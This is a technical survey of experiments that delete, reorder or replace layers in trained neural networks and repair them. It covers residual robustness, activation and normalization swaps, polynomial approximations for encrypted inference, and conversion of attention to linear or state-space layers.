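Deleting or moving layers in a trained network is a harsher test than training a different architecture from scratch. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them without retraining. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG, which has no residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one of the 54 residual blocks in a 110-layer ResNet had no noticeable effect, except for the few blocks that shrink the image, where deletion reduced accuracy modestly.

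### Why residual connections help

In a VGG, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting a layer gives the next one values of an entirely different kind. In a residual network, each layer only adds something to the vector that passes through. Two adjacent layers $f$ and $g$ turn $x$ into

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$

and in the reverse order they turn it into

$$x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

When $f(x)$ is small, $g(x + f(x))$ is close to $g(x) + J_g f(x)$, where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $x$. Both orders therefore give $x + f(x) + g(x)$ plus an interaction term, and the results differ by about

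$$J_g f(x) - J_f\, g(x)$$

If the layers' outputs and derivatives all have size $\varepsilon$, swapping the layers changes the result by an amount of size $\varepsilon^2$. Deleting $g$ removes a term of size $\varepsilon$. Swapping two layers should therefore do less harm than deleting one, provided each layer makes a small change.

The table shows this for $f(x) = \varepsilon x^2$ and $g(x) = \varepsilon$, starting from $x = 1$.

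| $\varepsilon$ | Original order | Reverse order | $g$ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.221 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

With small steps, swapping changes the result by 0.021 and deletion changes it by 0.1. With large steps, swapping does more damage than deletion.

Veit and colleagues describe a residual network as a collection of paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, and the error rate was then only about 20%. Error also rose smoothly as they shuffled more of the blocks. They compare the network to an ensemble, in which no single member is essential. The comparison is loose because each block receives the sum of the signals from earlier paths, not each signal separately, so the paths are independent only if the layers are linear.

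### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran similar tests on transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights and 12 to 48 layers. They later added Qwen and Llama models. They deleted layers one at a time, then separately swapped each pair of neighboring layers, and ran the altered models on a million tokens of the Pile without retraining. The altered models' top prediction for the next token matched the original models' 72–95% of the time. Models with more layers were more robust.

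Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the model's predictions, spreading its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, as the derivation predicts for small changes. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia partly because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and partly because each of its layers has fewer weights.

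An earlier test suggests that removing a layer does even less harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. But perplexity, like loss, can stay nearly the same when the top prediction changes. If two words have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, moving 0.01 from the first to the second reverses their order.

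Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how often deleting one block changes a model's top prediction, leaving out the first and last blocks. In the fully trained OLMo-2 7B, a deletion changed the top prediction for 13% of tokens in general text, averaged over the blocks. In Pythia-160M, which has only 12 blocks, the average was 37%. Comparing each model with a copy retrained from a different random seed, on the same text, would show whether retraining changes more or fewer predictions than deleting a block.

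### Four proposed stages of inference

To explain why the damage depends on depth, Lad and colleagues propose that language models process text in four stages. In the first, detokenization, the early layers combine tokens, which are often fragments of words or names, into meaningful units. Attention heads in these layers put more of their weight on the five preceding tokens than later heads do, and attention contributes more relative to the MLPs. The damage from deleting the first layer fits this account, since later layers then receive vectors that lack the immediate context.

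In the second stage, feature engineering, the layers build up information about meaning. The evidence comes partly from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Probes for a word's meaning in context grew more accurate up to about the middle layers and became less accurate after that. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the vector after each layer to get an early prediction of the next token. In the second stage, these predictions were still far from the final one, so the model had made little progress toward choosing the token.

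About halfway through the network, the early predictions start moving toward the final one. Lad and colleagues call this third stage prediction ensembling, because many components seem to contribute to raising the probability of likely tokens. There are more "prediction neurons" here, which are MLP units that raise the probability of particular tokens. If many units favor the same token, losing one layer's contribution usually won't change the result, which would explain the robustness to deletion.

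In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons. The MLPs also make their largest changes there, and the predictions become more certain. When the researchers took a group of five layers from the second half of the network and ran it twice, the final predictions became even more certain. They first called this last stage residual sharpening, and the 2025 version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls it residual calibration.

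The evidence for the stages is mostly correlational, and Lad and colleagues present them as a hypothesis. The boundaries are approximate, one layer may contribute to several stages, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### Shuffling, repeating and parallel running

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the middle layers of trained models, mainly Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They kept Llama's weights frozen, except in a side test where they trained the model to recover from skipped layers. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful. Harm is measured by the median score on five benchmarks for Llama and the average score on a set of language tasks for BERT.

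| Change | How the middle layers run |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All at once on the same input, with the averaged output fed back in, three times in total |
| Random order | One after another, shuffled |
| Reverse order | One after another, from last to first |
| Parallel | All at once on the same input, with the outputs averaged |
| Skip | Not at all |
| Middle repeat | The center layer takes the place of every one of them |

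Most changes lowered scores gradually as they affected more layers. Even running the layers in reverse order did better than skipping them, so the layers evidently still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than it did in training. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

Sun and colleagues suggest that looping helps because some layers contribute only after others have done their part. Simple arithmetic may also play a role. If $M$ layers run in parallel and each output includes the layer's input, averaging them gives

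$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

which adds only $1/M$ of the layers' combined change. Repeating the step makes up for some of the shortfall. This fits their finding that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when they put nearly all the layers in parallel.

Replacing the middle layers with repeated copies of one of them badly hurt the model's performance, so the middle layers can't all be doing the same job. The repetition pushed the internal vectors outside the range that later layers normally receive. A model trained from the start with weights shared across layers doesn't have this problem, because its weights have adapted to repetition.

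Copying a single layer into its neighbor's place does much less harm, at least in GPT-2 Medium. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) found that replacing layer 4's weights with layer 5's raised perplexity by 5.5%, and the reverse raised it by 6.6%. Deleting layer 5 raised it by 5.1%, so replacing that layer with a copy of layer 4 was no better than removing it. Replacing both layers with the average of their weights did far more harm. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 1.85, about 50 times as large as for either copy. Two layers can therefore have similar effects even when their weights are very different.

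The results also depended on the task. Under most of the changes Sun and colleagues made, scores fell fastest on arithmetic word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and science questions (ARC). They fell more slowly on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. When the middle layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K.

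One wrong answer suggests why running layers in parallel may hurt arithmetic more than common sense. The problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes, each with shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. With a few middle layers running in parallel, Llama set up the right multiplications but got 50.50, 70.50 and 142 instead of 49.50, 67.50 and 126. The first two errors are small, but any error makes the answer wrong. In a common sense question, a similar disturbance may leave the best option ahead of the others.

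### Removing connections from a trained network

Some kinds of robustness don't require residual connections. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) removed randomly chosen connections from a trained AlexNet, which has no residual connections. They altered one layer at a time and measured how often the correct ImageNet label was among the network's five highest-ranked answers. The intact network scored 79.1%. It still scored at least 70.8% after losing half the connections into any one of the last three convolutional layers, but the same change reduced the score to 60.7% in the second convolutional layer and 26.9% in the first.

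Removing more than 70% of the connections into a later layer reduced the network's performance by less than 30%. The fully connected layers near the output were even more robust, probably because AlexNet was trained with dropout on those layers. Removing whole units generally reduced performance more than removing the same share of scattered connections. A unit that loses half its inputs can still respond to roughly the same pattern, but if the whole unit is removed, the network may have no other unit that detects that pattern.

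AlexNet and the transformers are both most fragile at the first layer, but the two tests measure different things. Cheney and colleagues weakened AlexNet's layers, and the network still used their output. Deleting an entire convolutional layer from AlexNet would cut the only route from input to output.

### Redundancy, self-repair and gradual refinement

Researchers offer three main explanations for why a transformer can still work after losing a layer. Other layers may already perform the same function (redundancy), later layers may compensate for the loss (self-repair), or each layer may make only a small adjustment to the developing prediction (gradual refinement).

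Middle repeat fails, so strict redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Similar representations are also an unreliable sign that a layer is redundant. When Garcia used CKA, a measure of how similar representations are, to choose one layer to remove from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 9.6%. Choosing the layer whose swap with a neighbor changed the predictions least limited the rise to 2.5%. When three layers were removed, perplexity rose by 24.3% with CKA and 10.2% with the swap method.

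Gradual refinement has better support, at least in the second half of a model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn on ten GSM8K problems. If a later layer normally adds $\Delta$ to the vector and adds $\bar\Delta$ after the skip, they measured

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta - \bar\Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

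For adjacent layers $f$ and $g$, the numerator is the size of $g(x + f(x)) - g(x)$. This is the interaction term from the derivation above, so the measure directly tests whether interactions between layers are small.

Interactions between layers were strong in the first half of the model and much weaker in the second. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one, so these layers are not redundant. They seem to make separate adjustments that depend little on one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped second-half layers only at earlier tokens, this had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few of the last layers. The second half apparently produces few intermediate results that the model reuses.

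They also trained linear maps between the representations of a shallow and a deep Qwen model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. Each layer would then do less of the computation, which fits Lad and colleagues' finding that deeper models are more robust. But gradual refinement doesn't explain why models still work after deletions in the first half, where layers depend on one another much more than in the second half.

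Tao and colleagues measured how the effect of deleting a block changes during training. In six runs of Pythia-160M, deleting one block changed 29% of top predictions early in training and 37% at the end. Over the same period, the average size of a block's contribution grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the vector leaving the block. The first-order argument assumes small contributions, so it is a poor approximation for this model.

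Tao and colleagues then applied disturbances of equal relative size at both points in training, and the effect on the output was slightly smaller at the end. Deleting a block therefore became more harmful because the blocks did more, not because the rest of the network became more sensitive. The lower sensitivity could equally reflect self-repair or a general tolerance of disturbances. They also tried disturbances in other directions. The response depended on the direction, but they identified no compensation specific to the missing block. Their results leave open whether self-repair matters in other models.

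### What a high average can conceal

Qwen3-8B kept 92% of its original average score on four benchmarks after the removal of one layer chosen by Garcia's swap test. It kept all of its score on WinoGrande and 96% of its score on both HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, but 75% on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the exact last word of a passage.

An average over ordinary text can hide even larger losses. If the results of calculations make up 1% of the tokens in a test, losing all ability to calculate lowers a model's agreement by at most one percentage point.

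Small errors also accumulate in long answers. Suppose that deleting a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a ten-step solution succeeds 90% of the time instead of 99%, and a 500-step solution succeeds 0.7% of the time instead of 61%. On a multiple-choice test that requires one such judgment per question, accuracy would fall by only 0.9 percentage points.

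Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36. As they removed more, its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell gradually, but its accuracy on the competition problems of AIME 2024, which take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The intact model solved more problems when it had more tokens to reason with, but extra tokens hardly helped once two or three layers were gone. When the layers were chosen by one common method, the share of answers stuck in verbatim repetition rose from 10% to 40% after one layer was removed and to 100% after two. Further training on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the repetition but did not restore the original accuracy.

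Accumulating errors are only part of the cause. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not build up over several steps. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%, and repair training raised it to only 51.1%. In separate tests that removed one layer at a time, removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and programming tasks but barely affected summaries of news articles. Some of the faulty programs had unbalanced parentheses, and there, as with the sums, an approximate answer is useless.

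The researchers also did repair training aimed at GSM8K, using solutions generated by the intact models. This raised the reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. The reduced Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the intact model.

Far more training may not restore the lost ability either. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public model whose developers had removed half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens, with the original model as teacher. Even after further repair training, it did not regain the original's 58% accuracy on the simple sums. However, the developers report better results after additional training on selected mathematics and code, which the public version had not received. Shrestha and colleagues do not conclude that recovery is impossible.

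## Replacing components of a trained model and repairing it

Repair training recovers only part of what a language model loses when researchers delete many of its layers. It works much better when they replace a component rather than delete it. Researchers have replaced the activation functions, normalization steps and most of the attention layers of trained models, and the repaired models often score within a few points of the originals.

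The procedure is similar in each case. The new component starts with as many of the old weights as it can use. If it differs a lot from the old component, it first trains alone to reproduce the old component's output, minimizing $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, where $h$ and $\hat h$ are the old and new outputs on the same input. Then the whole model trains briefly, either on text or on the original model's predictions. Training on the predictions is called distillation, and it usually minimizes the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

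Suppose a text continues with "cat", but the original model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. Training on the text raises the probability of "cat". Distillation pushes the repaired model toward 0.6 for "dog", so it copies the original's mistakes along with its knowledge. High agreement or error consistency after distillation is therefore partly a product of the repair. It shows that the new design can represent the original's function, at least on inputs like those used for the repair, but it doesn't establish Betker's claim that the two designs would reach that function independently.

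Repairing a model on text isn't an independent test either, because the model keeps most of its trained weights. Results showing how little repair a model needs and how it behaves on inputs unlike the repair data are more informative.

### ReLU in place of GELU or SiLU

In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced the activation functions of two trained language models with ReLU. Because ReLU outputs exact zeros, a computer can skip much of the next multiplication. Falcon 7B originally used GELU, and Llama 7B used SiLU (Swish with $\beta = 1$) inside its gated units. The replacement alone lowered accuracy, a drop shown only as a curve in the paper, and training on web text quickly recovered most of the lost accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy before the replacement and after repair on 30 billion tokens, about 3% of Llama's original training. TriviaQA tests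 factual recall.

| Model | Average of nine tests | ARC-Challenge | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, GELU | 66.8 | 40.2 | 74.5 | 40.4 |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU | 65.2 | 39.1 | 69.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 7B, SiLU | 68.4 | 42.1 | 73.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama 7B, ReLU | 67.1 | 40.1 | 71.5 | 49.6 |

Factual recall hardly changed, but the models got worse at predicting the exact last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the text used for repair may have caused part of the decline, since the original models in this comparison were not trained further. Falcon scored about the same on MMLU with either function, 27.7% with GELU and 27.9% with ReLU, but guessing gives 25%, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that the replacement preserved performance.

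The repair used text rather than the original model's predictions, so distillation can't explain these results. A simpler explanation is that the replacement changes little. The outputs of ReLU and GELU never differ by more than 0.17, and they differ most for inputs near −0.75 and 0.75. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that training with GELU pushes most of the summed inputs below zero, where GELU's output is already small, so replacing it with ReLU mostly turns small numbers into zeros. After one epoch of repair, an image transformer called MaxViT-Tiny scored 70.15%, compared with 70.30% before, and its weights had barely changed. In Falcon, 94% of the MLP values were exactly zero after the conversion. These results don't show that a trained model could be repaired after GELU was replaced with a function as different from it as tanh.

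### Polynomials for encrypted data

Some replacements are meant to copy the old function as closely as possible. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, so a user could send an encrypted prompt and receive an encrypted answer. CKKS, the usual scheme for neural networks, can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so engineers must replace GELU, softmax and the division in normalization with procedures built from these operations, usually polynomials.

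A polynomial can follow GELU closely over a limited range. For example,

$$p(x) = 0.5x + 0.2966x^2 - 0.0145x^4$$

stays within 0.07 of GELU from −3 to 3. Outside that range, the highest power takes over.

| Input | GELU | $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 2.995 |
| 6 | 6.000 | −5.1 |
| 10 | 10.000 | −110 |

If the −110 reached a unit in the next layer unchanged, the same polynomial would turn it into about −2 million, so a single out-of-range input can ruin the whole computation.

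Engineers usually measure the range of each activation function's inputs on sample data and fit the polynomial to that range. A wider range generally requires a higher degree, which makes the encrypted computation slower. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) therefore first trains the network to keep those inputs in a narrow range, then fits a separate polynomial for each layer. A range that suits one model may not suit another. According to *MOAI* (2026), one published method fitted GELU from −8 to 8, but the language model BERT-base needed −20 to 10.

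Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, measured how often inputs leave the fitted range. Their digit classifier, with ranges measured on MNIST, was 97.8% accurate there. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, 5.18% of the unaltered images pushed at least one value out of range. Small rotations, shifts and noise raised this to 12.3%. For a larger classifier of photographs, unaltered images from a new test set caused no such failures, but 46.7% of slightly altered ones did. The original networks would have returned ordinary answers for all these images. Kern and colleagues prevented the failures by computing ranges that no permitted input can exceed. This lowered the larger photograph classifier's accuracy by about two points and the others' by almost nothing.

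Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, describe replacing functions in the language model Llama 3 8B with polynomials. To find out how accurate the polynomials had to be, they added random errors to the outputs of the original functions in all 32 layers. Errors of up to 0.0023 left perplexity essentially unchanged. When they set a separate limit for each kind of function, they could allow errors of up to 0.02 for SiLU, which reduced the average degree of its polynomials from 64 to 23. They caution that a polynomial's errors are systematic, so the finished model needs its own test. They also found that the ranges were similar overall on two collections of text but differed in some layers.

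### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A normalization step is harder to replace because it adapts to each input. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens. The step then becomes linear, and its effect can merge with the next layer's weights.

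Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly on text after each replacement. They also added a penalty that kept $\sigma$ similar across positions. As a control, they gave other copies the same amount of training with LayerNorm left in place. The table gives the loss on unseen text of the same kind.

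| GPT-2 size | Training steps | Original | LayerNorm kept, further training | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067 compared with the control, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. The models without LayerNorm did better than the originals only because they had trained further on this kind of text.

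The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, which the loss doesn't show. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. This is partly because a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP could no longer lower the model's confidence. These neurons add a large vector that changes every token's score by about the same amount, which alone would barely affect the probabilities. But the vector also increases $\sigma$, so LayerNorm shrinks the differences between scores. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2, halving the difference lowers the leader's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. This can't happen when $\sigma$ is fixed, and Baroni and colleagues confirmed that the neurons no longer affected the loss.

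A fixed $\sigma$ also removes a protection against unusual inputs. LayerNorm turns both (1, −1) and (100, −100) into (1, −1) before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, whereas dividing by a constant leaves the second vector 100 times as large as the first. On the Pile, which contains symbols missing from the repair text, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130. A very small number of sequences caused this, and the median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09.

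Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, showed that all the LayerNorms can be removed at the same time if they are faded out gradually. Their models mixed LayerNorm with a linear step, and the share of LayerNorm fell smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. GPT-2 Large ended with a loss of 2.623, almost the same as the control's. Compared with removing the LayerNorms one at a time, this method gave GPT-2 XL a slightly higher loss (2.531) but a much lower loss on the Pile (2.65 instead of 130).

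Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the last LayerNorm, just before the model computes its scores, is the hardest to remove. Without it, a model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly by making its final vectors longer, which makes every prediction more confident. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps these vectors' length near a fixed target.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

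Attention is the most ambitious replacement, because nothing else in a transformer moves information between positions. To avoid storing a key and a value for every earlier token, linear attention replaces the exponential $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt d)$ with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ here turns a query or key into another vector. Leaving out the division by the total weight, the sum over earlier tokens then becomes

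$$\sum_{j \le t} \big(\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j = S_t\, \phi(q_t), \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\, \phi(k_t)^{\mathsf T}$$

The table of numbers $S_t$ summarizes everything so far and stays the same size however long the text is.

The saving comes at the expense of exact recall. Suppose that each key has two entries, each value is a single number, and $\phi$ leaves keys and queries unchanged. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) makes $S$ equal to (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes $S$ to (11, 15), and the same query now returns 11. Gated DeltaNet, a newer version, reduces such interference in two ways. It first lets the old entries fade, giving a table $\tilde S_t$. Then it looks up what this table returns for the new key and moves that answer part of the way toward the new value:

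$$\tilde S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S_t + \beta_t\big(v_t - \tilde S_t k_t\big)\,k_t^{\mathsf T}$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the input.

State-space layers such as Mamba work in a similar way. Apart from a term that passes the input $x_t$ straight to the output, they compute

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ can depend on the input. $B$ acts like a key, $x_t$ like a value and $C$ like a query. The conversion method in *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) uses this correspondence to start a Mamba layer from the trained attention weights. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) goes through an intermediate stage, converting standard attention to linear attention first and then using the resulting weights to start the Mamba layers.

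### One conversion step by step

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights by replacing every attention layer with a version of RWKV, a recurrent design that keeps a table of fixed size.

1. They copied the original query, key, value and output matrices into the new layers.
2. They ran each new layer beside the attention layer it would replace and trained it to produce the same output, using 100 million tokens in short sequences of 512.
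3. They removed the old attention layers and trained all the weights to match the original model's next-token probabilities, using 250 to 700 million tokens.
4. They trained the model on ordinary text in sequences of 16,384 tokens, using another 100 million tokens.

The whole process took less than 0.005% as many tokens as the original training. For the 7-billion-weight model, the best version scored as follows.

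| Test | Original (%) | Converted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| LAMBADA | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.0 | 55.8 |

The 72-billion-weight model lost more on MMLU, falling from 83.4% to 77.5%.

Goldstein and colleagues also report that skipping the second step made the model much worse, even after longer training. Starting the new layers from random weights was consistently worse than copying the old weights, but still gave surprisingly reasonable results. They take this as a sign that transformers store factual knowledge mainly in the MLPs, which the conversion keeps. Freezing the MLPs during the third step significantly lowered performance, however, so the MLPs apparently have to adapt to the new layers.

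Goldstein and colleagues trained a converted model with 7 billion weights on the predictions of the 72-billion-weight Qwen. It beat the ordinary 7-billion-weight Qwen on five of seven tests, by up to 2.5 points, but scored five points lower on MMLU. Distillation can therefore move a model back toward its original function or toward a different one, depending on which model supplies the predictions.

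*RADLADS* uses distillation throughout, so its results can't show how well a converted model would recover without it. *Flexformer* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing linear replacements for attention in the language model RoBERTa. Replacements that use unbiased estimates of softmax severely lowered scores, while two others, trained to reproduce the original attention weights, came close to full recovery. The two groups also used different $\phi$, so distillation may not explain the whole difference.

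### Recall from long texts

The largest loss is in retrieving facts from long texts, which general benchmarks such as MMLU don't measure. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, hid facts in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asked models to find them. The original Qwen2.5-7B found them every time. A version converted by Goldstein and colleagues found them 0.1% of the time, though it scored 65.7% on MMLU.

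Other conversions kept more of this ability. *LAWCAT* (2025) reports that a Mistral 7B model converted to linear attention still found the hidden information over 90% of the time in texts of up to 22,000 tokens. Mistral models converted with an earlier method failed completely beyond 2,000 tokens. How much recall a model keeps therefore depends heavily on the conversion method, and probably on how hard the test is.

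*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) traced the loss to a few attention heads. When a text lists an item and its price on each line, such as "scallops:50", some heads collect the item and price at the end of the line. Others attend to the line end that matches the question and copy the price. Bick and colleagues switched off each head of Llama-3.2-1B in turn to see which ones mattered for this task. They kept the most important heads and converted the rest to state-space layers by distillation. The table gives the average score on each group of tests as a percentage of the original model's. The second group includes MMLU and math problems as well as retrieval from a supplied text.

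| Attention heads kept (of 512) | Knowledge and common sense | Retrieval-heavy tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 100.1 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 101.3 | 95.0 |
| All (distilled without conversion) | 103.0 | 98.2 |

The model found the right entry in a list 13% of the time with no heads kept and 99% of the time with ten, about as often as the original model.

The last row is a control that was distilled with all its attention heads in place, which separates the effects of distillation from those of the new layers. On LAMBADA, the original scored 60.1%, the model with ten heads 54.2%, and the control 56.0%. About 4 of the 6 points lost therefore came from the distillation procedure.

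Linear models trained from scratch also have poor recall, so failed repair is not the only cause. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that they match transformers on standard benchmarks but recall much less from a text of 2,000 tokens. The size of the state may not be the only cause either. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports that Mamba models lag well behind transformers even when the question comes before the text and they need to store only the relevant tokens. In the layers that matter most for retrieval, the model often has not yet identified those tokens.

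### Repair on the model's own answers

Raje and colleagues recovered both recall and much of the ability to reason. They converted Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, keeping every fourth attention layer and replacing the other 27 of 36 with Gated DeltaNet. The first stages of training resembled those of *RADLADS* and used 1 billion tokens. In the next stage, which used another 2 billion, the converted model generated answers, and training brought its probabilities for each token closer to the original model's.

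Training a converted model on its own answers addresses the accumulation of small errors. In ordinary distillation, the text before each prediction is always correct or comes from the original model. When the converted model writes a long solution, each mistake changes the text it reads next and the state that summarizes that text, and the model has never trained on such states. The table gives accuracy in percent, with step-by-step reasoning on the math tests.

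| Test | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, converted | MiMo-7B, original | MiMo-7B, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden in long texts | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |

The ability to solve difficult reasoning problems recovered last. Scores on MATH-500 rose early and leveled off near the original model's, while scores on the AIME competition problems were still rising when training ended. Goldstein and colleagues found a related weakness in a converted reasoning model, which gained less than the original from writing longer solutions.

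The perfect recall needs qualifying because the last training stage included synthetic retrieval tasks much like the test, over texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. On the longest texts with several questions, MiMo scored 76.2% before conversion and 100% after it, so it clearly learned something new during the conversion. Common-sense performance fell, however. On short general tests, the converted Qwen kept 87% of the original's performance, and MiMo kept 94%. In *RADLADS*, by contrast, general scores survived and recall did not. The abilities that survive a conversion therefore depend on what the repair training includes, as well as on the new layers. *Thinking Slow, Fast* likewise reports that the choice of distillation data strongly affects the converted model's abilities.

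Raje and colleagues also tested how much each kind of repair contributed, using Qwen3-4B and 400 million tokens. Training on the converted model's own answers gave 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.5% for distillation on the original model's answers and 17.1% for distillation on existing texts. They separately replaced the same share of attention layers with layers that attend only to nearby tokens, without distillation. Qwen then scored 17.4% on MATH-500 and found almost none of the hidden facts. They also gave MiMo a more compact form of attention and repaired it with ordinary fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens, and it then scored 27.0% on MATH-500. These conversions used different replacement layers, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation, but they provide no evidence that a model keeps its abilities by itself when most of its attention changes.

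### Factual knowledge and refusals

Most of these replacements preserve factual knowledge fairly well. Switching to ReLU left TriviaQA scores almost unchanged, and the best 7-billion-parameter *RADLADS* model kept 92% of the original model's margin above chance on MMLU.

There is much less evidence on whether a converted model still refuses harmful requests, and it is indirect. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved groups of weights between models with and without safety training and traced refusals mainly to the MLPs and the middle blocks. Converting the attention layers initially leaves the MLPs unchanged, so refusals could survive. But the repair also changes the MLPs, and none of Raje and colleagues' repair data, which covered web text, code, mathematics, general instructions and retrieval tasks, was aimed at harmful requests. Replacing GELU with ReLU changes the MLPs directly. General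 benchmarks would not reveal a loss of refusals in either case, because they contain few requests that a model should refuse.

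## Joining parts of separately trained networks

Repair training changes a model's old weights to suit a new part, so a good score afterwards doesn't show that the two fitted together to begin with. Stitching allows much less adjustment. Researchers take the first part of one trained network and the last part of another, freeze both, and train only a small map between them. If $A_{\le i}$ is network A up to layer $i$, and $B_{>j}$ is network B after layer $j$, the stitched network computes

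$$h(x) = B_{>j}\big(S(A_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

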